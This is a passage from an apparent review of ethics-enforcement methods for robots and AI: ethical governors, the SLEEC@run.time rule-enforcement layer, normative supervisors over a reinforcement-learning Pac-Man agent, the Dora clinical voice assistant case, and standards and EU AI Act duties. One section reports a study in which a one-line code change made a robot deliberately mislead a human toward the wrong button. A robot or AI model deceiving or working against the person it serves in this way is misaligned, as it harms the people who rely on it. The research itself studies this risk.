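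Ronald Arkin designed an early *ethical governor* for armed military robots and named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the program proposes lethal force, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the robot does not fire. Otherwise, the governor checks that the mission requires an attack, then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage.

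Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone programmed to propose attacking every enemy it identified. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. When it found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, the governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The demonstrations used invented weapon data, and the team did not count successes and failures. The team also assumed that the drone could tell soldiers from civilians, which is the main difficulty at a funeral.

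Alan Winfield's *consequence engine* simulates what would happen to nearby people after each action the robot could take. The robot then follows a rule given in Winfield (2014). If a person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot does what is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous to the person, even if that means getting in their way.

The team tested this with a second robot standing in for a human heading for a hole. The hole was virtual, and the researchers gave its location to the first robot. The first robot intercepted the "human" every time. They then added a second "human" that was in danger at about the same moment and ran the experiment 33 times. The robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it always had time to save one. In the videos, it sometimes started towards one "human", noticed the other, turned round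 and arrived too late for either.

In those runs, each choice the robot made was a reasonable application of the rule at that moment, but the sequence of choices failed because the rule didn't account for a rescue already under way. Testing the decisions one at a time would have missed this problem. The team had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought that ethicists should write it. But the team hardly needed an ethicist to write an instruction to finish one rescue before starting another, and that instruction would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 runs.

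A later experiment used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe a game in which one robot, playing the human, walks towards one of two buttons without knowing which is correct. The other robot knows, and about once a second it predicts where each of its five possible actions would leave them both. It scores each outcome for the human with the formula

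q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the human's final distance from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a metre away from it scores almost 1. So when the human heads for the wrong button, the robot waves its arms and points to the right one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the robot used its own score instead of the human's, it went straight to the correct button and ignored the human. When it used the negative of the human's score, it waited until the human was about to win and then pointed to the wrong button. They ran only a few trials of each version, but those are enough to show that the same mechanism for predicting and steering people's behaviour can be used for whatever goal someone gives it. This also applies to an enforcement layer for SLEEC rules.

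### Three regions of the ethics state space

SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for their rehabilitation robot, follows written rules and does not simulate consequences. They define its task using an *ethics state space*, which covers every state of the robot and its surroundings but describes only the features that matter ethically. It has three regions:

- In an *ethics-respectful* state, no rule applies.
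- In an *ethics-critical* state, the conditions of at least one rule hold, and the robot can still return to a respectful state by doing what the rule requires. De Sanctis and colleagues call each required response an *obligation*.
- In an *ethics-disregarding* state, the system's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. This can happen because the robot has no rules, because the rules fail to cover something important, or because the robot does not carry out its obligations.

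A system is *ethics enforceable* if, whatever changes, some set of obligations would bring it back to the respectful region. The enforcement layer must find those obligations and have the robot fulfil them.

### One cycle of rule S2

The layer works in a loop that software engineers call monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The executable rule model at the centre of this loop is an Abstract State Machine, a set of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, change these values". At each step, a computer simultaneously carries out all the instructions whose conditions hold. The instructions for SLEEC rules follow the nested reading of "unless".

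The rehabilitation robot's rule S2 covers breaks between exercises. Its exceptions are, in order, too few repetitions, earlier encouragement and physical problems. Suppose a patient stops after seven of ten squats.

1. **Monitor.** The robot's camera and motion-recognition software count the squats. The monitor converts the count into statements that the rules can use: it is training time, the patient is not exercising, and the patient did too few repetitions. It also records that the robot has not yet encouraged the patient and that there is no sign of a physical problem.
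2. **Analyse.** A component called the enforcer sends these values to a server that runs the rule model. The server clears the previous obligations and evaluates all the rules. For S2, the trigger and the first exception hold, but the second exception does not.
3. **Plan.** The server returns one obligation, which is to encourage the patient.
4. **Execute.** The executor translates the obligation into tasks the robot can perform, such as speaking a sentence, and passes them to the robot's *behaviour manager*, the software that schedules everything the robot does. The behaviour manager gives these tasks priority over whatever it had planned before.

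If the patient stays seated, the monitor now reports that the robot has given encouragement, and in the next cycle S2 requires the robot to ask on its screen what the patient would like to do.

The handover in the last step keeps the layer simple. The layer does not need instructions for moving an arm or crossing a room, so engineers can connect it to a different robot by rewriting the parts that communicate with the hardware. The handover also means that the layer cannot make anything happen by itself. Before the robot acts on an obligation, it must be in a *quiescent* state, in which it can safely change what it is doing. For example, a robot helping someone out of a chair should not let go to deliver a reminder.

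Bans fit this arrangement less well than positive duties. R3, the ALMI robot's rule about a person on the floor, forbids an emergency call for four minutes after a refusal. Arkin's governor could enforce such a ban because every proposed attack has to pass through it. De Sanctis and colleagues explain how an obligation overrides already planned tasks, but not how the layer would stop the robot's own planner from making a call two minutes after the refusal. To enforce R3 reliably, engineers would need a checkpoint that every call has to pass.

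The trace also shows that the result depends heavily on the order of the exceptions. The table gives the result of S2 for a patient who has both stopped exercising and developed a physical problem from the exercises.

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What S2 requires |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| No | Yes | Show the next exercise after a minute |
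| Yes | No | Encourage the patient to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

The patient gets a nurse in only one of the four combinations. The third row is probably the worst, because the robot would urge a patient who stops early from pain to carry on. Only the robot's ordinary program could protect that patient.

### Whether "no rule applies" means "respectful"

By the definition above, the system is in an ethics-critical state when the patient stops for a rest, because S2 then applies. It is also in one when a patient is ready for lunch, because another rule requires the robot to deliver the meal. Nobody has done anything wrong in either case, and "critical" seems to mean only that a rule requires the robot to do something.

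The definition also misclassifies some states after the robot has done everything required of it. Suppose S2 leads the robot to suspend the session and alert the nurse. The patient is still hurt and not exercising, so the conditions of S2 continue to hold during training time and the system still counts as ethically critical. Another rule covers a patient who wants the door closed in a room that is too warm. The robot must close the door and alert the nurse, which leaves the room as warm as before, if not warmer. In both cases, the return to a respectful state depends on the nurse.

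A better definition would count a state as respectful when the robot has no unfulfilled obligation. A state with a resting patient would then be respectful until the minute was up, and so would a state in which the robot had alerted the nurse. The other SLEEC tools judge compliance in a similar way, by checking whether each response came within its deadline.

But the better definition would not help with missing rules. The enforcement layer can't distinguish a respectful state from a humiliation that no rule covers, because the rules require no action in either case. Somebody outside the loop, most obviously the patient, has to notice the difference.

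### 750 cases without a mistake

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcement layer on the nine rules for their rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 cases by giving random values to the conditions in the rules, and derived the expected obligations for each case from the rules themselves. A program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, fed the cases to the layer as though they came from the robot's sensors and recorded the tasks the layer returned. The layer ran on a separate workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi.

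The layer chose the expected obligations in all 750 cases. The delays, in milliseconds, were short:

| Part of the system | Mean | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that runs the rule model | 1.68 | 8 | 64 |
| Enforcer, including that server | 43.6 | 56 | 297 |
| Whole layer, from new condition to instruction | 76.1 | 93 | 104 |

The enforcer's longest time exceeds the whole layer's because the researchers measured the layer's delay only for updates that led to an obligation. Many updates lead to none, and then nothing goes back to the robot. Evaluating the rules took about 2% of the average delay, and most of the rest went on passing messages between programs. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when the rule allows a minute. The figures leave out the time the robot would need to work out that a patient has stopped exercising, or to understand an answer, which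 could easily take longer than everything in the table. They also leave out the time the robot takes to reach a quiescent state and act.

A second set of tests measured how the delay grows with the number of rules. The researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. A clause is either a rule's default or one of its exceptions. They ran 50 cases on each rule set, or 5,500 in total. The rule server's time grew roughly in proportion to n^2.07, where n is the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses multiplies the time by about 4.2.

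This growth is unlikely to cause trouble soon. The rehabilitation robot has 23 clauses, and the largest published rule set that De Sanctis and colleagues found, for a driverless car, has about 58. The server averaged 15 milliseconds on a slightly larger artificial set and took less than 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses. The largest artificial set has 1,200 clauses, and a team with that many would probably have more trouble understanding them than running them. If the trend continues, the server would need about four seconds for that set, which is too slow for a conversation but acceptable for many rules with deadlines in minutes.

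### What the perfect score measures

The evidence supports only the claim that the layer does what its rules prescribe. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude more broadly that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles expressed as SLEEC rules. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so a case in which the robot encourages an injured patient to continue counts as a pass.

For example, the test included the rule for starting a session, whose published version contains the apparently mistaken "not" that would keep the robot from ever asking permission to leave the door open. If the rule model follows the published text, the layer enforced that mistake in every case where it arose, and the perfect score includes those cases. Even a layer with a serious error in how it interpreted "unless" would have scored 750 out of 750 if the program that generated the answers had the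 same error.

The result is still good evidence of fidelity. With no failures in 750 random cases, the failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.4% (3 ÷ 750, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence), provided that future cases resemble the ones tested. The researchers could improve on this with little effort by checking every combination of conditions for each rule separately. That would take fewer than 150 cases, because no rule in the set has more than about four yes-or-no conditions, apart from the time of day at which it applies. Random testing would then be useful mainly for finding unwanted interactions between rules.

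The simulated sensors are a larger limitation. For S2 to alert the nurse, the robot must correctly recognise that the patient has stopped, did too few repetitions, has already received encouragement and has a physical problem. If it recognised each condition 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would alert the nurse in only about 66% of the cases where the rule requires it (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), even with flawless enforcement. The last condition is presumably the hardest to recognise, since some patients hide pain. De Sanctis and colleagues simulated perception so that errors in the TurtleBot's own sensors would not affect the results. This is a sensible way to test the enforcement layer, but a team would need separate evidence about perception before relying on the layer.

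Each case also tests a single moment with a random combination of conditions, so it cannot show the robot reversing an earlier decision. Winfield's robot failed because it kept reversing its decisions, and rules with thresholds could cause similar behaviour. For example, the rule model defines a room as too warm at 26 degrees. If the temperature hovers around that point, the robot might close the door for a patient who wants privacy, then ask to open it again when the room warms slightly. A test that ran for an hour with slowly changing conditions could reveal this behaviour.

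De Sanctis and colleagues also ran S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot. In their video, ARI demonstrates an exercise and, in another situation, asks the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This shows that the layer can control a real robot of roughly the intended kind. But the prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the patient's one-minute rest in S2, or the deadline or the ban in the ALMI robot's R3.

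Testing whether the *rules* are right would require answers that don't come from the rules themselves. For example, several nurses and patients could read descriptions of 100 situations, without seeing the rules, and say what the robot should do in each. Researchers could then compare their answers with the robot's behaviour. Agreement would almost certainly be below 100%, partly because the nurses and patients would disagree among themselves, but the situations in which most of them disagreed with the robot would show which rules to revise.

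### Supervising agents that learn

When a robot's program has learned its behaviour from experience, another question is how well the program still works if something else keeps overriding it.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, studied how to enforce ethical rules in the arcade game Pac-Man. Their player learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and coming to prefer those that earned more points. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, it can also eat the ghosts for a while, for extra points. The researchers declared eating ghosts unethical and added a *normative supervisor*, a program that checks the available moves against a set of norms and removes any that would break one. If every move would break a norm, it picks the least bad one and records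 the situation. The supervisor reasons in a *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of obligations and permissions in which exceptions can override general rules.

They had the trained player play 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
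| Eat no ghosts and stay out of whole areas around the pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the simple norm, the supervisor prevented nearly all ghost-eating, and the player lost only the points for eating ghosts. In nearly all the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a passage between two frightened ghosts. The supervisor usually took about a millisecond to reach its conclusions, similar to the rule server in SLEEC@run.time.

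In the bottom row, Pac-Man could not win without entering the forbidden areas, because some of the food was there. In the row above, it lost most of its games even though it does not need power pellets to win. The extra ban on eating them created more places where the ghosts could trap it and conflicted with what the player had learned. The player still rated the move onto a pellet as its best option, but the supervisor kept removing that move, and the next-best option was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then waited beside the pellet until a ghost arrived. A care robot whose learned behaviour favours an action that its guardrail forbids might get stuck in a similar way, for example outside a room it may not enter while the patient inside waits for lunch.

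Unlike the 750 cases, these experiments measured what happened after the decision. In an early test of a norm that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man once ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule, because both moved onto a power pellet at the same instant. Checking moves against norms would have found no fault, and the researchers noticed only because they were also counting the ghosts eaten. Counting eaten ghosts is far easier than counting humiliated patients, partly because the meaning of "eat" is clear.

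One way to resolve the conflict between player and supervisor is to teach the player the norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same supervisor during training, on a smaller version of the game with one ghost, and can also keep it running during play. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) relies on training alone. The player loses points whenever it breaks a norm, and a neural network learns to avoid the penalty. In one version, violations of the norm against eating ghosts fell from 3.71 per game to 0.009, while the share of games won rose from 84% to 93%.

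Conflicting norms were harder to enforce. When the researchers also required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in each game, it had to break one norm or the other, so they gave priority to eating the ghost. With one learning method, Pac-Man failed to eat a ghost in time in under 4% of games and otherwise ate about one per game, the minimum the conflict allows. With the other method, it failed in about 41% of games and won only 18%.

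Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also found that strict priorities can backfire. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a driverless car will never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk of one. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a tiny loss on a more important one. This is sensible for most purposes, but whoever chooses the numerical setting is making an ethical decision, such as how much extra collision risk a punctual journey is worth.

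Changing a norm also takes longer through training than in a supervisor, where an engineer can edit a rule in minutes. To find suitable penalties for a set of norms, the researchers ran 100 trials and trained five players in each. The longest training took about five hours per player on one processor core, so a full search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours.

### Using the rules in training and as guardrails

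Calinescu and colleagues propose using SLEEC rules both in the training data and in guardrails that restrict the running robot. Developers would first connect each capability in the rules to something the robot can detect or do, for example by linking `humanAssents` to the outcome of a spoken exchange. The ALMI robot would then learn from examples of falls in which the user does or does not assent, and of meal announcements that it should make or postpone.

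The Pac-Man results give some reason to expect this combination to work better than either part alone. A robot that has learned to respect refusals will not keep trying to make a call that its guardrail blocks, and the guardrail can catch failures of learning. But Calinescu and colleagues present this as a stage in a proposed process and report no measurements of it, and results from a Pac-Man maze are weak evidence of how well it would work in a flat with a frightened person.

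Their example shows how a mistake can arise in translating a rule into a guardrail. The revised rule R3' allows the robot to call for help when a user on the floor does not respond, which was the main reason for the revision. The guardrail they describe for R3' blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or a more urgent event occurs, such as a smoke alarm. An unconscious user can't assent, so without such an event the guardrail would block the call that R3' requires. The description may be shorthand for the full rule, but if an engineer implemented it as written, the robot would behave worse than under the original R3, whose ban ended after four minutes.

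The guardrails also need to initiate actions as well as block them. A guardrail that only blocks actions could enforce the ban in R3', but not the four-minute deadline, because if the robot did nothing after a fall, there would be no action to block. Enforcing the deadline requires something like the enforcement layer of De Sanctis and colleagues, which commands the robot to act.

Developers could update such guardrails without fully retraining the robot, which is an advantage over training alone. But an update could also leave the robot stuck, like the Pac-Man that waited beside a forbidden pellet. Suppose a user decides that the robot may no longer enter the bedroom, and a developer adds this rule to the guardrail. The robot has learned to deliver the morning medication there, so it may go to the bedroom door every morning and stop. It would be obeying the new rule, but the user would not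 get the medication. After changing a guardrail, a team should therefore check both that the robot obeys the rule and that it still does its job.

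## Case reports, standards and law: use outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, an ethics case must cover a product that one organisation sells and other people rely on. The first such product on which PRAISE was tried was Dora, an automated voice assistant that phones patients after operations. Official standards and the European Union's AI Act add requirements, although fewer of the Act's duties apply in December 2026 than the EU originally planned.

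### The Dora workshops

The company Ufonia makes Dora, which holds routine follow-up conversations by telephone and picks out patients who need to speak to a human clinician. When Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, described the trial, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. (Kaas also led the fairness example about diabetes, which is a separate project.)

Dora's best-tested use is follow-up after cataract surgery. In one study, researchers compared its recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's output. Dora flagged 94% of the patients who needed attention and correctly passed 86% of the rest. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls in routine use, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

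Three of the paper's six authors worked at the University of York and three at Ufonia. They applied the argument in four workshops, which were semi-structured discussions that followed the modules of PRAISE. Two other people were involved early on. The team covered benefits, harms, autonomy, transparency and justice for four groups, but left out environmental damage to keep the work manageable. The table lists some of what they identified.

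| Group | Benefits | Risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Convenience, no travel costs, consistent care | Missed complications, bias, loss of privacy | Limited consent; some pressure to change how they speak |
| Clinicians | Less routine work, more time for skilled work | Less practice for trainees, burnout, unclear legal liability | Little individual say over whether to use Dora |
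| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, more capacity | Trouble connecting IT systems, legal and reputational damage | Not assessed |
| Ufonia | Profit, reputation | Financial loss, legal and security problems | Not assessed |

The last two cells in the right-hand column are "not assessed" because PRAISE considers autonomy only for people close to the system.

The evidence was strongest for practical benefits. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median rating for whether they would recommend Dora was 9 out of 10. An economic analysis compared 92 patients followed up by Dora and 97 who had the standard follow-up, and estimated a saving of about £2,550.

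The benefits to clinicians were much less certain. Handing routine calls to Dora might reduce burnout by removing repetitive work, or increase it by leaving clinicians with only difficult cases. The effect depends largely on how the hospital uses the time it saves, which Ufonia doesn't control.

Some patients can't use Dora because, for example, they have a cognitive impairment or don't speak English. Kaas and colleagues suggest that these patients may still gain from the extra capacity, and mention a cataract service where the average time to follow-up went from six weeks to "a target of 3-4 weeks", though a target is weaker evidence than a measured wait. In the review of routine calls, 273 calls (27%) did not end in a completed conversation. Many of those patients were probably out, but some may have hung up because they could not follow what Dora was saying. A team looking for people with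 a reasonable objection to Dora might start with them.

### Consent, blame and an assumption about "undue"

The team concluded that Dora doesn't deceive patients and that it bases its recommendations on relevant clinical facts. Consent was harder to establish. Kaas and colleagues accept that patients have limited capacity to give informed consent, but treat answering the call and staying on the line as implicit consent. This seems rather weak evidence of consent, since a patient may stay on the line because hanging up could mean missing a check-up.

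Individual clinicians generally can't consent either, because their hospital decides whether to use Dora. They can intervene at the start, but less easily once Dora has its list of patients. Kaas and colleagues see an inherent trade-off, because much of Dora's value is that it can phone 80 patients at once, and no clinician could supervise that many conversations.

The team worried that clinicians might therefore become a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. A clinician might be liable for following a bad recommendation from Dora or for ignoring a good one. The workshops found that the developer and the hospitals had considered this risk to clinicians less thoroughly than the risks to patients, hospitals and the company.

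In the justice workshop, the team first looked for the role combinations that PRAISE treats as ruling out deployment. They found that none clearly arises, but only by assuming that the constraints on patients and clinicians are not "undue". Whether those constraints are undue was the point most in doubt, and the team had left it open in the autonomy workshop.

Kaas and colleagues justify the assumption by comparing Dora with existing NHS practice. Patients can often opt out of a treatment pathway without having opted in, and individual clinicians already follow protocols chosen by their department or a national body, so Dora may constrain them no more than usual. The comparison does not establish that the usual arrangement is acceptable, but a critic would have to explain why a telephone call about cataracts should meet a higher standard than other hospital care.

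The team next considered whether Dora might entrench existing inequalities, and thought it might. Patients with poor English, complicated needs or a dislike of the telephone could receive worse care than others, or feel that they did. The participants then looked for adjustments that would make the distribution fair. Their suggestions included:

- letting patients choose a call from a human
- giving patients a number to ring with concerns
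- having hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure
- clarifying who is responsible when something goes wrong.

These adjustments are sensible and mostly cheap. But the team also concluded that many structural factors may need to change before Dora could be used without anyone affected having reasonable grounds to object. By the team's own account, the case did not yet support its main claim, although hospitals were already using Dora routinely. Kaas and colleagues say that this reasoning should take place before deployment, with a review afterwards. In this trial, all of it took place after hospitals had reorganised their clinics around the calls, and the suggested adjustments did not include suspending Dora.

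### What the trial can support

Kaas and colleagues call their results interim because the workshops included only a narrow group. They planned to add patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, technical staff and regulators. Until those people take part, the case relies on the authors' own estimate of what patients and clinicians might object to.

Even with a wider group, PRAISE would still lack a way to compare different kinds of benefit and harm. The team also needed better ways to measure psychological effects and to judge whether consent was informed, and a comparison with the safety of calls made by humans.

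Half of the authors worked for Ufonia, the company that sells Dora. Ufonia's staff knew how the system worked and could produce its hazard analysis and other internal evidence, which an outside team might not have obtained. But the company gains from a favourable conclusion, so the judgement that many risks to patients "have been sufficiently managed" needs independent confirmation. The patient survey is not fully independent evidence, since all three Ufonia authors also worked on it. The warning about clinicians is fairly credible because Ufonia had no obvious reason to invent it.

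The York authors also had an interest, since Porter and Habli helped to create PRAISE. The paper concludes that PRAISE is surprisingly practical and revealed issues that people might otherwise have overlooked. It may well have done, but the trial had no comparison group, and six well-informed people who spent four workshops discussing Dora without PRAISE might also have noticed that clinicians could get the blame. As a case report, the trial shows that a team can work through the pattern for a real product and produce specific proposals, but it can't show that the proposals came from using the pattern or that anyone's care improved.

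No completed case seems to have followed. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists only the 2023 paper under "PRAISE in action". That page is undated, and a company could have finished a case without publishing it, so this is weak evidence that none exists. But an unpublished case would do little to help patients understand why a machine was calling them.

### IEEE 7000 and BS 8611

A company designing a system like Dora can use IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. The design team first describes how and where people will use the system. It then asks stakeholders about their values from the viewpoint of three ethical theories. Utilitarianism concerns the system's consequences, virtue ethics its effects on people's character, and duty ethics what people owe one another. The team ranks the resulting values, enters them in a register and derives requirements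 from them. It then uses an analysis of ethical risks to turn those into detailed system requirements.

The register is meant to make each requirement traceable to the value behind it. For the ALMI home-care robot, autonomy would be a value, and "the robot should ask before it calls for help" would be a requirement derived from it. R3, with its trigger and deadline, would be a system requirement. Anyone who later wanted to delete the "unless" clause from R3 could look up which value it served.

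Unlike the method of Townsend and colleagues, IEEE 7000 ranks values for the project as a whole. This ranking shows the organisation's priorities but settles few decisions by itself. For example, a team that ranks safety above autonomy still has to decide whether a slight bruise justifies overruling a person's refusal.

The standard covers concept exploration and development, so it largely stops applying when the system goes into service. It also governs the process, not the result. A team could consult people, rank their values and trace every requirement, and still build a robot that many users resent. Published accounts of the standard in use don't settle how often this happens. Like the Dora trial, they are weakened by coming mostly from people close to the work, such as Sarah Spiekermann, who helped to lead the group that wrote the standard.

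BS 8611:2023, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, is closer to ordinary safety engineering. The British Standards Institution first published it in 2016 and revised it in 2023. Designers who follow it look for *ethical hazards*, which are possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm, much as they look for physical hazards such as sharp edges. Typical ethical hazards include deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. The designers assess the risk from each hazard and then try to reduce it.

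This resembles the non-maleficence argument in PRAISE, and a team could copy its results into the risk matrix with little extra work. But ethical risks are equally hard to estimate in both. An engineer can measure how hard a robot arm presses on a hand, but would struggle to estimate how likely a lonely user is to mistake the robot's politeness for affection. BS 8611 is also only guidance, so its recommendations are binding only if a customer or regulator adopts them.

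Calinescu and colleagues treat IEEE and British standards as inputs to the ALMI robot's rules, alongside binding law. This seems right, because the standards set out what a team should ask and record, and someone still has to turn the answers into rules.

### A defence plan with a contract behind it

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group proposed three tools in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021). A checklist helps developers think about the ethical questions a system raises. A risk matrix records each risk, its likelihood and consequences, and what the developers will do about it. For projects with greater ethical risk, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which sets out how it will assure the Department of Defence that the system meets legal and ethical requirements. The method came from researchers and was not official policy.

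A plan of this kind partly answers the objection that ethical principles can't be enforced. If the plan is part of the contract, the customer can refuse to accept a system when the contractor hasn't carried out the plan. But the contract is between the military and its supplier. A civilian who lives near a target has more at stake than either and no right to see the plan, much of which may be secret. Under PRAISE, that civilian would be among the people who must have no reasonable objection.

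### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act places its main duties on *providers*, who develop systems or sell them under their own name, and *deployers*, who use them in their work. Most of the duties that matter for ethics assurance concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a certain kind of product or a safety component of one. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and the product category depends on Annex I.

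These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them. Its recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies.

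| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as manipulative techniques and most emotion recognition at work | Applies since February 2025, with two new bans on sexual imagery since 2 December 2026 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since August 2026 |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
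| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Formally applies since August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |

If Ufonia offered Dora in the EU today, patients would have a right to know that they were talking to a machine, but the more demanding duties would take effect later.

*Risk management.* Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also consider new risks that emerge from monitoring after sale. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 9 doesn't specify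 who decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the company that wants to sell the system will usually decide first.

Article 9 covers much of the non-maleficence argument and extends beyond physical safety to fundamental rights. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Clinicians' unclear legal position was one of the main worries in the Dora workshops, and Ufonia can't resolve it through design. Article 9 also doesn't require providers to show that anybody benefits. Kaas and colleagues noticed the same gap in emerging regulation generally, though they point out that Britain's health technology assessors do expect evidence of benefit.

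Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* is part of the law firm's guide to the EU AI Act. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must make this assessment before they start using most types of system listed in Annex III. Deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must do the same.

The European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked for assessments that continue throughout a system's life, involve the people affected and draw on human rights expertise. The Digital Omnibus puts more emphasis on convenience. It lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire, which may come with an automated tool. Reusing good work is reasonable, but a care home could answer the questionnaire in an afternoon without speaking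 to a resident, and a data protection assessment is unlikely to mention whether residents feel humiliated.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, which is mainly verification rather than validation. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies.

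The postponement does not mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter from the other two duties. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, and a high-risk system that goes on sale before they do generally stays outside the Act until someone significantly changes its design. Providers therefore probably have no system that they must monitor under Article 72 today. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

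### Robots that the Act may miss

The exemption for existing systems could last a long time. It covers a type and model, so if a company sells one robot before the deadline, it may keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new duties. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply in any case, by August 2030.

This gives companies a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged. Suppose a company launches a robot in early 2028 that is legally a medical device, and users hate how it handles refusals. If correcting the fault counts as a significant change, the whole robot comes under the Act. The Omnibus does not define how large a change must be to count as significant, so a company may not know whether rewriting a few SLEEC rules would qualify.

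Calinescu and colleagues regard the Act as mandatory for the ALMI robot because they intend the robot for use in the EU. However, a mobile robot with an arm is probably machinery, and the Omnibus has moved machinery into a category where most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028, including ones on risk management, monitoring and serious incidents. The fundamental rights assessment is not among the requirements listed for inclusion.

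Whether the ALMI robot is high-risk depends partly on what each component is for. The Omnibus excludes components that only assist users or make life more convenient, which seems to cover the meal reminder. The component that detects falls and calls for help is meant to reduce a risk to health, so it would probably count as a safety component. Even then, the robot would be high-risk only if product law also required an outside body to assess it.

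A dressing robot might qualify as high-risk by another route if it estimated users' distress from their vital signs, as Assadi and Inverardi propose. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use of biometrics, and a regulator could well decide that estimating distress this way counts. A public care home that deployed the robot after December 2027 might then need to assess its effect on fundamental rights, which it would not need to do for a robot that did not estimate emotions. The Commission had not adopted its final classification guidelines by late November 2026, according to Legal 500.

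Critics disagree about what is wrong with these changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give the EU more time. Someone who shares ENNHRI's concerns could agree that the changes mostly add time, but object that people will spend longer without protections they need. Both would have reason to worry about enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had still not appointed supervisory authorities a year after the August 2025 deadline.

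### Arguments, records and what happens after deployment

The table compares what these documents require a team to produce. It also includes the two NHS clinical safety standards, which apply to most uses of Dora. DCB0129 is for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use it.

| Document | Main output | Does it require a reasoned argument? | Does it continue after deployment? |
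|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Ranked values and requirements traced to them | No, but it requires records of the reasons for each requirement | Largely not |
| BS 8611 | Assessment of ethical risks | No | It gives advice on use as well as design |
| Australian defence plan | Plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements | Only an account of how the contractor will provide assurance | Depends on the contract |
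| AI Act, Article 9 | Risk management records and test results | No set form, but the technical documentation must demonstrate compliance | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | No, a completed questionnaire may be enough | Only if the deployer has to update it |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring plan and performance data | No | Yes |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Clinical safety case | Yes, about safety | Yes |

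The NHS standards are the only ones in the table that clearly require an assurance case, and they are about safety. A hospital that uses Dora must therefore argue that patients will not come to harm, but no document here requires it to argue that its clinicians have no reasonable objection.

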